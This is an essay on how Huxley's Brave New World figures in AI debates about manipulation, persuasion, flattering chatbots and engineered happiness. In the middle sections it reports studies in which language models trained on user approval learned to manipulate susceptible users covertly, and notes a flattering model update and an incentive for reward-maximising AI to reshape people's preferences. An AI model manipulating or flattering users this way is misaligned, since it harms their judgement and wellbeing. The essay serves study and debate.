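# Huxley's Brave New World in debates on AI, manipulation and engineered happiness

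## What does Brave New World describe, and what did Huxley say it warned against?

Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) is a novel about a world government that keeps its people content through breeding, training, entertainment and a pleasure drug. Writers on artificial intelligence use it as an example of control by pleasure, in contrast to George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, whose rulers govern by surveillance and torture. They also use it, when discussing what a good future would be like, as an example of a world that has gone wrong even though its people are happy.

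Huxley, an English novelist and essayist, wrote Brave New World in four months of 1931. It began as a parody of the hopeful utopias of H. G. Wells. The story takes place mostly in London in the year 632 "After Ford", counted from the first Model T. Citizens revere Henry Ford much as their ancestors revered Christ. Ten World Controllers run the planet as a single World State, which emerged after a Nine Years' War fought with poison gas and anthrax bombs. Its early rulers forced everyone to consume a yearly quota of goods. People refused in huge numbers, and the authorities machine-gunned eight hundred "Simple Lifers" at Golders Green and gassed two thousand lovers of old culture at the British Museum. The Controllers then decided that force did not work and turned to slower methods.

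### From the bottle to the island

Nobody in the World State has parents. Technicians fertilise eggs in a laboratory and grow the embryos in bottles, which travel along a conveyor for 267 days. Society has five castes, from the Alphas, who do the intellectual work, through the Betas, Gammas and Deltas to the Epsilons, who do the most menial work. For the lower three castes, technicians interrupt each egg's growth with X-rays, cold and alcohol, which makes it bud into as many as ninety-six identical embryos. They also give lower-caste embryos less oxygen to stunt their brains.

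Conditioning, the training that makes people like the life assigned to them, also starts in the bottle. Embryos destined for work in the tropics pass through alternating hot and cool tunnels and receive hard X-rays in the cool ones, so they develop a horror of cold. The Director of the London Hatchery tells his students that the secret of happiness and virtue is "liking what you've got to do".

A group of eight-month-old Delta babies crawls towards bowls of roses and bright picture books. Once the babies are happily busy with them, a nurse sets off a siren and then sends an electric shock through the floor. After two hundred such lessons, their aversion to books and flowers is permanent. A student understands that reading might undo the Deltas' conditioning, but asks why they should hate flowers. The Director explains that earlier planners had trained the lower castes to love nature so that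 they would pay to travel to the country, but they bought nothing else when they went. The World State now teaches them to hate the countryside but love country sports, which require both the trip and a great deal of equipment.

Older children learn in their sleep. The first experimenters tried to teach facts this way and failed. A boy could recite a sentence about the length of the Nile and still not know which river in Africa was the longest. Moral teaching works better because the children don't have to understand it. A recorded voice tells sleeping Beta children how glad they are to be Betas, 120 times a session, three sessions a week, for thirty months. Manipulation usually means influencing people by bypassing their judgement instead of informing it. Sleep-teaching goes further. The Director boasts that the mind that judges and decides will itself consist of the State's suggestions.

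Casual sex is almost a civic duty for adults, and a friend scolds Lenina Crowne, a young hatchery worker, for seeing only one man in four months. Mustapha Mond, the World Controller for Western Europe, explains the policy by comparing emotion to water in a pipe, which comes out in a powerful jet through one hole but only feebly through twenty. In the evening people go to the "feelies", films that the audience can feel as well as see, down to each hair of a bearskin rug. For any remaining distress they take soma, which Mond calls "Christianity without tears", a drug that lifts the mood, dulls pain and leaves no hangover.

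In *Brave New World*, conditioning changes what people want until it matches what they are going to get, while soma changes how they feel, whatever they get. Most of the contentment in the novel comes from conditioning, and soma relieves the discontent that remains. Later arguments about AI often mention one of the two but depend on the other.

Some people still don't fit in. Bernard Marx, an Alpha psychologist, is too short for his caste and bitter about it. His friend Helmholtz Watson writes slogans for a living and wants to write something more substantial. The World State sends such people to islands, where, Mond says, they will meet the most interesting company in the world. He adds that without the islands, he supposes he would have to put them all in the lethal chamber.

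The World State still uses some force. John, whom Londoners call the Savage, grew up on a Reservation in New Mexico where people still give birth, grow old and worship. His mother Linda was a World State citizen whose party had left her behind there, and he learned to talk about his feelings from a volume of Shakespeare. Bernard brings them both to London. Linda spends her days on soma and dies, and John, grieving, throws a hospital's soma ration out of a window and starts a riot among 162 Deltas. Police in gas masks spray the crowd with soma vapour, shoot the fiercest fighters with anaesthetic from water pistols, and play a recorded plea for everyone to be happy and good. Two minutes later the rioters are kissing one another. The scene is funny, but it is still a police operation. The electrified nursery floor is also a use of force, though the children are too young to remember it later.

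The novel contains no artificial intelligence. The World State uses 88 cubic metres of index cards to plan its population, human writers compose its propaganda, and the soothing voice at the riot plays from a sound-track roll. No machine in the book learns about the citizens or adapts to them. Mond even limits automation deliberately, and explains why when he argues with John.

### Mond against the Savage

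After the riot the police bring John, Helmholtz and Bernard to Mond's study, and most of chapters 16 and 17 is debate. Mond's case, with a first premise that he gives to a group of students in chapter 3, runs roughly as follows:

1. The world's population would starve if the machines stopped, and only emotionally steady people can be trusted to tend them.
2. People stay steady only if they get what they want quickly and never want what they cannot get.
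3. High art, free science and religion cannot survive under those conditions, or would upset them. Tragedy needs social instability, any discovery may be subversive, and people turn to God for consolation over losses that the World State has abolished.
4. Happiness and stability are worth more than art, science and religion.

Therefore the World State must do without all three.

Mond is a good opponent because he concedes so much. He agrees that *Othello* is better than the feelies. He was a talented physicist, and when his superiors made him choose between exile with his research and a career in government, he chose government, which he sometimes regrets. He keeps a Bible in his safe and thinks there quite probably is a God. He says that "happiness has got to be paid for" and considers these real losses worth bearing.

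John asks why the World State doesn't simply make everybody an Alpha. Mond replies that the Controllers tried this in A.F. 473, when they cleared Cyprus of its inhabitants, settled it with 22,000 Alphas, handed over all the equipment and left them to run the island. The Alphas farmed badly, went on strike in all the factories, and schemed to escape the low-grade jobs or to keep the high-grade ones. Within six years they were fighting a civil war. When 19,000 were dead, the survivors asked the Controllers to govern the island again. Mond concludes that a society needs a large majority who are content with dull work.

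Mond says that machines could do the dull work. His Inventions Office has thousands of plans for labour-saving processes, and factories could synthesise all the world's food, yet he keeps a third of the population on the land. He does this partly because every change threatens stability and partly for the labourers' own good. More than a century and a half earlier, the Controllers had put the whole of Ireland on a four-hour day, and the only results were unrest and a large rise in soma consumption.

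These experiments are weaker evidence than Mond claims, because both used conditioned people as subjects. The Alphas on Cyprus had been bred and raised only for Alpha work, and the Irish workers, bred for labour and organised amusement, unsurprisingly did badly with free time. The results show what happens when the World State stops serving people it has already shaped, but they reveal very little about people it has left alone. John also has only Mond's word for them. Wells disputed Mond's conclusion in *The Shape of Things to Come* (1933), which imagines a stable society of equals, produced by generations of reformed education, whose historians remember Huxley as a reactionary.

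John disputes the fourth premise rather than the evidence. He thinks a man who sits in a pneumatic chair with his girl and his chewing-gum may be degraded, even though he is enjoying himself. Mond asks by what standard, since the man is perfect as a citizen and "you've got to stick to one set of postulates". John replies by quoting Shakespeare to argue that a thing's value does not depend only on somebody wanting it. Their central disagreement is whether a life can be bad when the person living it has no complaint.

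Mond even has a substitute for danger, a compulsory monthly treatment that floods the body with adrenaline to provide the physiological benefits of terror and rage. John says he likes the inconveniences and wants God, poetry, danger, freedom, goodness and sin. Mond tells him that he is then claiming "the right to be unhappy", along with the right to syphilis, hunger, lice and torture. John replies, "I claim them all," and Mond shrugs.

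John asks to join his friends on the islands, but Mond refuses because he wants to continue the experiment. John retires to a disused lighthouse, where he whips himself as purification. Crowds fly in to watch, and he hangs himself.

### What Huxley said afterwards

In a foreword to the 1946 edition, Huxley wrote that the story's most serious defect was that John can choose only between "an insane life in Utopia" and life in a village that is hardly less strange. He said that if he rewrote the book, he would add a community of exiles living on the Reservation, with a decentralised economy, co-operative politics and technology that serves people instead of reshaping them. Their philosophy would be a "Higher Utilitarianism", which would put the greatest happiness second to humanity's "Final End", by which he meant something like mystical knowledge of God. He also admitted that John often talks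 more sensibly than his upbringing would allow. The foreword makes it harder to treat John's last defiant lines as Huxley's considered view.

Huxley also wrote in the foreword that clubs, firing squads and artificial famines are both cruel and inefficient. A really efficient dictatorship, he argued, would rule over people who "love their servitude". He expected governments to fund research into how to achieve this on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and to call it "the problem of happiness". They would first have to provide economic security. Then they would need better techniques of suggestion, a science for matching individuals to jobs, a less harmful replacement for alcohol and narcotics, and, in the long run, a eugenics programme. In 1931 he had set all this six hundred years in the future, but by 1946 he thought it might arrive within a century.

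He made the same case to Orwell in an October 1949 letter, reproduced in Letters of Note's *1984 v a brave new world*. After praising *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, Huxley doubted that the "boot-on-the-face" could go on indefinitely. He expected rulers to discover within a generation that infant conditioning and hypnosis under drugs were more efficient than prisons and satisfied their lust for power just as fully. They would change methods for efficiency rather than out of kindness. His forecast for the next generation failed, since no government came to rule by hypnosis. The broader contrast between the two novels, which the media critic Neil Postman later made famous, does not depend on that technique.

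In *Brave New World Revisited* (1958), a book of essays, Huxley argued that his predictions were coming true sooner than he had expected. His last novel, *Island* (1962), describes the kind of sane society he had found missing from *Brave New World*.

In *The Ultimate Revolution*, a lecture at Berkeley, Huxley (1962) was more guarded about the odds of scientific dictatorship. He still expected future scientific dictatorships to look more like his novel than like Orwell's, though he added that terror would never disappear. When a questioner pressed him on how likely such regimes were, he said he did not think the chances very great. He worried more about ordinary dictatorships brought on by poverty and population growth. He was also unsure that a World State could last, because its rulers must escape the heaviest conditioning to make decisions, and so might always get out of control.

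Huxley said in the lecture that the new techniques could make people enjoy a state of affairs that "by any decent standard" they ought not to enjoy. He was warning about rulers who would use enjoyment to keep their power. He also assumed that there is a standard for judging lives other than how much people enjoy them, though he did not say in the lecture what it is. People now use the book to make both points.

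### Wireheading

The same lecture links the novel to an idea that AI researchers have since adopted. In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats with electrodes in certain parts of the brain would repeatedly press a lever to switch on the current. Huxley told his Berkeley audience about similar rats he had seen in a laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles. By his account, they pressed the bar 18,000 times a day and ignored both food and the opposite sex. If kept from it for a day, they pressed it 36,000 times the next, until they collapsed. He said that a second group, with electrodes between a pleasure centre and a pain centre, hesitated for a long time before each press but always pressed again. Huxley also repeated a story from the neurologist Grey Walter about severely depressed patients who could cheer themselves up with a button on a battery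 in their pocket.

Wireheading means getting pleasure or reward by stimulating its source directly, instead of through the things that normally bring it. The term comes from the wire used to stimulate the brain, and people also use it more loosely for drugs that have the same effect. In AI, it means that a system tampers with its own reward. Developers often train AI systems by giving them a numerical score for good performance. A game-playing program would be wireheading if it learned to edit its score instead of playing better.

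Only part of the World State fits this definition. Linda, who spends her last weeks in a soma dream, is close to the rat pressing the bar. Lenina on the golf course is different because her games and company are real. The State has altered her wants instead.

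## Is influence by AI closer to Huxley's world or to Orwell's?

People who set Huxley against Orwell today are mostly repeating Neil Postman's *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985), a book about television. Postman argued that television turns everything it carries into entertainment, including news, politics and education. In the foreword, he wrote that Orwell feared people would ban books and rulers would hide the truth, while Huxley feared that nobody would want to read a book and the truth would drown in irrelevance. Postman thought Huxley might be right that "what we love will ruin us". The law professor Daniel Solove quotes the foreword at length on the blog of his company, TeachPrivacy.

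Postman's foreword draws a sharper contrast than the novels do. He says that Huxley's world needs no Big Brother, but the World State has ten Controllers, who prohibit Shakespeare and use electric shocks to make babies hate books. Oceania, the dictatorship in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, relies partly on amusement. The Party terrorises its own members, but most of the proles, the working-class 85% of the population, have no telescreen watching them at home. The Party keeps them quiet with a lottery, trashy films and sentimental songs composed by a machine, a forerunner of generative AI that has no equivalent in Huxley's novel.

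### From television to AI

Yaziji (2025), a professor of strategy at the business school IMD, applies Postman's contrast to China and the West. He matches China with Orwell because its government uses facial recognition and predictive policing to watch citizens and punish dissent, and he cites an estimate of more than 600 million cameras. He matches the West with Huxley because companies there use algorithms to hold people's attention and sell it to advertisers, and he calls their feeds a "digital soma". Yaziji admits at the start that this is an oversimplification, and by the end he has largely abandoned it. He notes that Western agencies buy data from private firms and that authoritarian states can use the appeal of consumer technology, and he expects the two models to merge.

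Research on state use of AI suggests that Orwellian surveillance is not confined to autocracies. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems used by states, including American number-plate readers, British facial-recognition vans and a Chinese policing platform. They expected the features that enable authoritarian practices to differ sharply between types of government, but found similar weaknesses in democracies and autocracies, such as gaps in regulation and operators who skipped required human checks. Police recording of number plates in Ohio, for example, is closer to Orwell's world than to Huxley's, because drivers are watched without being offered entertainment in return. The researchers chose systems from different political settings that had enough public documentation to examine, so the study doesn't show how common such systems are.

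The economist Sebastian Galiani, in *AI on Our Side*, treats the two novels as a dilemma. He worries that governments frightened of Huxley's world will restrict AI so tightly that they have to monitor how people use it, while authoritarian rivals pull ahead. This is a fair warning about laws that police users, but it applies much less to laws that regulate developers, since a regulator wouldn't need to read anybody's conversations to stop a company from training its chatbot to flatter people.

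Solove thinks Orwell and Huxley were both right, but paid too little attention to corporations. In both novels, the government controls people. Most people who talk to an AI system are using a company's product, and it is not obvious that the company wants to control them.

### Four questions in one

Whether an influence is closer to Huxley's world or to Orwell's depends on four things: who intends it, whether it works by pleasure or fear, whether people notice it, and whether they can refuse it. The table compares the two novels on these points with a commercial chatbot whose developers train it to give answers that people rate highly.

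| | Who intends it? | Pleasure or fear? | Do people notice? | Can they refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World State | The Controllers, as policy | Mostly pleasure, after conditioning | They know about the conditioning, but it has shaped how they judge it | Hardly; misfits go to islands |
| Oceania | The Party | Fear for Party members, amusement for proles | Party members do, constantly | No; the Party tortures dissenters until they agree |
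| Chatbot tuned for approval | The company wants approval and custom, but may plan no other effect on users | Pleasure | Often not | Yes, though attachment can make it harder |

Like the World State, the chatbot works through pleasure. But it differs from the regimes in both novels because a user can refuse it by closing the window, without the police intervening.

The comparison with Huxley is weakest on intention. Mustapha Mond knows what he has taken from people and can explain why. An AI company may have no plan to take anything from its users. Its engineers reward answers that people like, so whatever earns good ratings becomes more common. Influence can be harmful without a planner, so this difference is not enough reason to drop the comparison, though some people think it is.

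In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams and colleagues trained language models to win approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well towards the rest. Extra safety training helped in some cases but made the manipulation subtler in others. Because the researchers designed the susceptible users, the experiment shows what this kind of training rewards but doesn't measure how many real people would be manipulated.

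A milder case with real users followed in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had become excessively flattering. The company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### Can a chatbot instil opinions?

Much of the research cited in this debate concerns persuasion, which is different from control by pleasure. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, defines persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. A chatbot can change someone's opinion about tax or keep them content without doing the other. Experiments on persuasion therefore test only part of the Huxleyan claim, which is whether machines can supply people with opinions as the World State's sleep-teaching does.

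AI models can persuade people more effectively than human experts in a single conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a person, and then rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and a control group chatted about something non-political. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, had three weeks' notice and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control chat did, and the AI models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate experiment with real money, a conversation with AI raised donations to Save the Children by about 21 pence per person out of a £1 bonus,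 while professional fundraisers raised them by less than 7 pence.

The AI models seem to have been more persuasive than the human debaters because they wrote more. They wrote 294 words per message and the debaters wrote 54, and their lead disappeared when the researchers held them to human length and speed. Unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, and restricted ones made about 12. False claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones, and people could barely tell them apart. The restriction cut people's ratings of the arguments by nearly 12 points but their enjoyment by only about 6, so charm probably doesn't explain the advantage. Little of this resembles Huxley's feelies. It is closer to Postman's picture of truth drowning in information, except that people came away with more definite opinions.

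Most of the effect wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again five to ten months later, a shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9. For comparison, a Beta child in the World State hears the same lesson more than forty thousand times.

A chatbot that people use every day could also repeat a message to them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly dividing 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second used an ordinary chatbot, and a third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation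 moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone to sit through a debate.

This result is strong evidence against the idea that a chatbot can quietly give people political opinions. The reason could be that covert argument is weak, or that people seldom ask a chatbot about economic policy. Eight weeks of covert advice about something people bring up daily, such as their health or their marriage, might have a larger effect.

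People resist persuasion to some extent when they notice it. In an experiment on 60 British policy issues, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced its effect on every issue, by an estimated 2 points or more. The open attempt could still have worked much better if the amount of argument people hear matters most and a warning removes only some of the arguments' effect.

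Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked outside experiments for signs that AI was changing minds on a large scale and found none. Simon suggests this is likely because getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it. That obstacle matters less for a chatbot that people already enjoy talking to. Research on how that enjoyment affects people is closer to Huxley's subject than any debating contest is.

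### Flattery and attachment

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of these cases.

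The researchers then had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either flattered them or didn't. After eight rounds, the flattered group rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were, and they were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the chatbot's answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were keener to use it again.

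The resemblance to Huxley is strong here because the influence was pleasant and people mistook it for good advice. A developer who trained a model on their ratings would get more flattery without asking for it. However, the evidence for dependence is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because the researchers asked people after one conversation whether they wanted to return but did not track whether they did.

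Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed people for longer in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They made a language model more or less friendly by directly altering its internal activity. The friendliest versions joked, claimed to have feelings and showed interest in the user, while the least friendly were formal and distant. They assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions, with conversations of five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

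In the first session people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had narrowed to 4 points. Yet people who used the warm versions reported about 6 points more sadness when their conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to psychological or social health from the four weeks of use. Moderately warm versions produced the most enjoyment and the most attachment, so a company seeking to maximise either would choose moderate warmth over a chatbot that declares its love.

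Psychologists distinguish "liking" an experience from "wanting" more of it, and in this trial the two began to separate. The participants' behavior was far less extreme than that of Huxley's bar-pressing rats, but the pattern resembles theirs more than it resembles the effect of soma, which reliably delivers the contentment the World State promises. A product that people want more as they enjoy it less fails even by Mond's standards. One can object to it without deciding whether engineered happiness would be bad, because it doesn't produce much happiness.

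The evidence on loneliness is less clear. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports another four-week randomised trial. It compared a text chatbot with neutral and engaging voice versions, and personal conversations with impersonal ones (*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, 2025, also describes this design). By the end, people were slightly less lonely, but they also socialised slightly less with other people and had become more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The researchers point out that, because everyone in the trial used a chatbot, holidays or the season might explain the changes in loneliness and socialising.

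The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes one study in which an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as a human stranger. In another study, daily texting with an AI companion helped less than texting with a randomly chosen person, though participants had briefly met that person face to face beforehand.

The longer-term signs are worse, but the evidence is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and questioned 439 of them again about a year later. Heavier use for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with others. But the study did not assign anyone to use the service, so people whose lives were already getting worse may have turned to the chatbot for comfort. More than 60% of the participants also dropped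 out, though the researchers corrected for this statistically. Of the 439 who answered again, 108, or about a quarter, had stopped using chatbots altogether.

### Surveillance that people enjoy

Yaziji's prediction that the two models will merge has already come true in one respect, because the services that please people also collect data about them. Before chatbots became popular, Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, described a single business in which companies manipulate people into giving up data, and the data makes people easier to manipulate. Olof-Ors and Smit (2025), in *Simulated Affection, Engineered Trust*, extend the argument to chatbots. They think that people will confide more, and more often, in a machine that seems like a friend. They also expect such users to lose sight of the company behind it and to resist regulation, since a change to the software would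 feel like interference in a friendship.

Olof-Ors and Smit present an argument rather than an experiment, but the trial by Kirk and colleagues allows a partial check. Participants rated their comfort with sharing personal information at 68 out of 100 on average, far above their scores for the other signs of attachment. The warm versions of the AI raised that rating by only about 2.5 points over the cold ones. The subject of conversation mattered more, and by the fourth week people who had been discussing their emotions were 9 points more comfortable with disclosure than people who had been discussing politics. Friendliness does seem to encourage disclosure, but people are also fairly comfortable confiding in a cold AI.

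Orwell's Party had to put a telescreen in its members' homes and frighten them into living with it, whereas a chatbot company gets a written record of its users' worries because they like talking to its product. If the company uses that record only to keep its customers, the arrangement looks more like Huxley's world. But a government that obtained the record would have something the Party never managed to collect from the proles, and the users might not notice any change. Sania and colleagues found that states had already repurposed administrative records for law enforcement and political punishment.

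## Why do alignment writers reject a future of engineered happiness?

The chatbots in these studies mostly change people's opinions and moods a little. Researchers in alignment, which is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want or what is good for them, also worry about far more capable systems. If someone told such a system to make people happy, it might do what the World State does and change the people instead of their circumstances, because that was easier.

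### Changing the worker instead of the work

An AI manages a hypothetical town of 100 workers, 40 of whom are content with their jobs. It has 60 units of resources and aims to make as many workers content as it can. Improving a job enough to satisfy the worker takes 10 units, while conditioning a worker to like their current job takes 1. If the AI uses all its resources to improve jobs, it improves six, and 46 workers end up content. If it uses them all for conditioning, it reaches all 60 discontented workers, and all 100 end up content. The AI will choose conditioning even if it has no malice or love of power.

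The result changes if the score depends on what the workers wanted beforehand. The six improved jobs still count, but the 60 conditioned workers are doing work they would have disliked before, so conditioning them scores no higher than doing nothing.

| | Do nothing | Improve jobs | Condition people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers content by the preferences they hold afterwards | 40 | 46 | 100 |
| Workers in jobs they would have liked beforehand | 40 | 46 | 40 |

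Telling the AI to satisfy people's preferences instead of making them happy doesn't help. Huxley's conditioned workers sincerely prefer the jobs they have, so somebody has to decide which preferences count.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give this problem a mathematical form. Researchers often describe an AI's task as a set of possible situations, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads to each situation, and a reward function that scores every step. The AI looks for the plan with the highest expected total score. Carroll and colleagues add the state of mind of the person the AI serves, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, which the AI's actions can change. Each state of mind has its own reward function. They call a problem "normatively ambiguous" if no single plan is best by all the reward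 functions the person could come to have.

In one example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob dislikes the idea, so the first exposure scores minus 100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so every later exposure scores plus 100. If the AI adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, the total is positive from the third exposure onwards, which gives the AI an incentive to convert him. Carroll and colleagues think that recommender systems trained over long periods to maximise clicks have a similar incentive. They also prove a more general result for simple cases in which a person can change once and never change back. If the changed person would on average be more satisfied than the unchanged person could ever be, an AI that adds up satisfaction moment by moment will choose to change them, provided it plans far enough ahead.

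An AI that judges everything by a person's final preferences has even more freedom to manipulate them, because their original objections no longer count at all. Carroll and colleagues compare this to training chatbots on people's ratings, which can reward flattery.

Judging by people's initial preferences would protect the workers in the town, but it can trap people in views they would otherwise outgrow. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns that a man approves of his own unhealthy habits of thought and keeps encouraging them, even though he would otherwise have come to question them. By the same reasoning, an AI that took over the World State and served its citizens' existing preferences would have to leave their conditioning in place.

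Making the AI plan less far ahead is not a reliable solution either. Converting Bob might no longer be worthwhile, but the AI would have more incentive to show him clickbait, which gets his attention but eventually loses his trust.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing whose preferences count and find that each either allows influence that people may not want or makes the AI too cautious to be much use. The most careful rule, which they propose themselves, lets the AI act only if every reward function the person could come to have rates the result at least as highly as doing nothing. If the workers in the town object to being conditioned, and conditioned workers would hate the improved jobs, much as Huxley's Deltas hate books, the rule forbids both conditioning the workers and improving the jobs, so 60 people stay in jobs they dislike.

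The mathematics may not be enough to tell which changes are bad. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can also describe influence that seems desirable. If the AI's easier option were a course that taught workers to see the point of their jobs, many people would approve, though the numbers in the table would be the same. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people usually manage, without a theory, to help friends whose preferences are changing.

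Some later work tries to control the influence itself. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes measuring how AI systems shape people's preferences and limiting that influence so that it supports people's agency and long-term interests. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the question from single users to whole populations, whose values also change between generations. Both approaches still need a way to tell good influence from bad, which requires a view of what makes a life go well.

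### The pill that feels like discovery

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who helped found the field of AI alignment, argued against hedonism in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007). Hedonism holds that a life goes well exactly to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks suffering. The futurist Greg Stock had told Yudkowsky that pills simulating the joy of scientific discovery would soon replace the real thing because they would be much more fun. Yudkowsky agreed that such pills were probably possible but said he would make sure never to take them.

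He first separates the effects of an action from the reasons for it. People tend to do things that make them happy, but happiness may be only one of their reasons. To reduce all value to happiness, a hedonist has to show that nothing else ever counts, which is much harder than showing that happiness always matters.

Yudkowsky concludes that full value needs both a real achievement and someone to enjoy it. He would see no value in a screensaver that made beautiful pictures in a closed room where nobody saw them. In science, full value needs a genuine discovery and a person who takes joy in it, but the pill provides only the joy.

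Yudkowsky's objection to the pill doesn't depend on his knowing that it was a pill. He says he wouldn't enter a simulated world even if he could take another pill to forget that he had done so. He is deciding which future to aim for, and forgetting the decision would not make that future any more real.

He then applies the argument to freedom. He would value a future less if an "external puppet master" had arranged it, even if the people living there never found out and their states of mind were exactly the same as they would be without one. In the town, this means 100 workers who had found jobs they liked would be better off than 100 workers whom the AI had conditioned, even though both groups have the same number of contented people.

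The essay does not mention Huxley, but it describes parallels to both of the World State's main methods. Stock's pill is like soma, and even more like Mond's monthly substitute for danger. The puppet master corresponds to the Controllers.

Yudkowsky relies on his own intuitions and presents the conclusion as a fact about his own values. The argument shows that a person can consistently want more than happiness, but not that Stock would be wrong to take the pill. This limited conclusion still matters for alignment, because an AI that maximised happiness might give the pill to everyone, including the people who would refuse it.

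### What Fun Theory adds

Rejecting the pill leaves open what a good future should contain. Yudkowsky took up that question in *Fun Theory*, a series of essays from 2008 and 2009. He had already sketched an answer in *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002), which rejected direct stimulation of the pleasure centre and proposed an endless supply of new and complex problems instead. The essays discussed here don't mention the World State, so the comparisons with it are not Yudkowsky's.

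In *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), a summary of his Fun Theory series, Eliezer Yudkowsky notes that making a video game easier doesn't always improve it, and he thinks the same is true of a life. He wants the future to remove drudgery so that people have room for difficult and interesting work. The World State does almost the opposite, since Mond keeps the drudgery and breeds people who will not want anything harder.

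Yudkowsky's *Complex Novelty* (2008) discusses Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who lives as software and has altered himself to find carving table legs completely absorbing. He has made 162,329 of them. Yudkowsky finds this horrifying because Peer learns nothing new from the latest leg, and he thinks a mind that changes so little is hardly experiencing time at all.

Novelty could run out, since learning to solve one kind of problem makes similar problems less interesting. Yudkowsky answers that a more intelligent mind gains more interesting problems than it loses. Chimpanzees can amuse themselves for years with tasks that would bore a person, but they will never enjoy solving a Rubik's Cube.

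The World State takes the joke literally when it stunts the brains of lower-caste embryos. Unlike Peer, who altered himself, the Epsilons never consented. But Yudkowsky objects to Peer's life too, so consent can't be his only concern. Some of his readers thought he was too hard on Peer. One defended the pleasure of making things without having to learn from each one, and another could not see why solving one more arbitrary mathematical problem was better than carving one more table leg.

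*Free to Optimize* (2009) asks how much a powerful AI can help people before their lives stop being their own. Suppose an AI's goal is for you to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that you will earn $999,750, so it gives you $250. Your effort made no difference to the total, even though you seem to have earned 99.975% of it, because the AI would have given you the whole million if you had done no work. An AI that gave you a million dollars unconditionally would interfere less, because every dollar you earned would then add to the total.

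This leads to the awkward conclusion that the same $250 can be more or less intrusive depending on how the AI decided to give it. Yudkowsky accepts this because he thinks people sometimes care about how they reach a goal as well as whether they do. He makes an exception for goals such as curing cancer, where only the result matters. As a possible solution, he suggests that an AI could give people a world with better rules, keep those rules stable and understandable, and leave people to plan their own lives. In the World State, by contrast, very little in a Beta's life depends on her decisions.

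Yudkowsky's *31 Laws of Fun* allows for altering people's minds, but advises trying to improve the environment first and then preferring small alterations to large ones. In the town, that would favour improving jobs even at ten times the price, but leave conditioning available as a last resort.

### How much pain to keep

Yudkowsky is least certain about suffering. *Serious Stories* (2009) begins with the fact that great stories are full of pain, which might suggest that a world without pain would not be worth living in. Mond makes a similar point about tragedy. But Yudkowsky thinks good stories and good lives have different requirements. People can go for years without a disaster and not feel their lives are empty.

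Yudkowsky then considers a proposal by the British philosopher David Pearce, who wants to use genetic engineering and nanotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life. Pearce would replace pain with different degrees of bliss as a source of motivation. One objection is that people can only appreciate happiness by contrast, so mild pleasure would become the new agony. Yudkowsky doubts this because some people are born unable to feel pain, and he has never heard that they find a lack of pleasure unbearable. He thinks Pearce is very probably right that the project is feasible.

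Yudkowsky is attracted to an alternative he calls the "path of courage". It would remove the kind of pain that destroys people, such as torture, starvation and endless exhaustion, and make people strong enough to bear the rest. They could still break a leg or have their hearts broken. John the Savage accepts much more suffering, including disease and torture. Yudkowsky's path would keep love and accept the risk of heartbreak, which the World State prevents mainly by preventing love.

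He does not claim to have won the argument against Pearce. He wonders whether he is just afraid of a world so different from his own, and whether children who grew up without cancer or slavery would want to abolish heartbreak next. He answers "I don't know" to his own question about whether there is any point in delaying that last step.

### Orwell's essay and Huxley's novel

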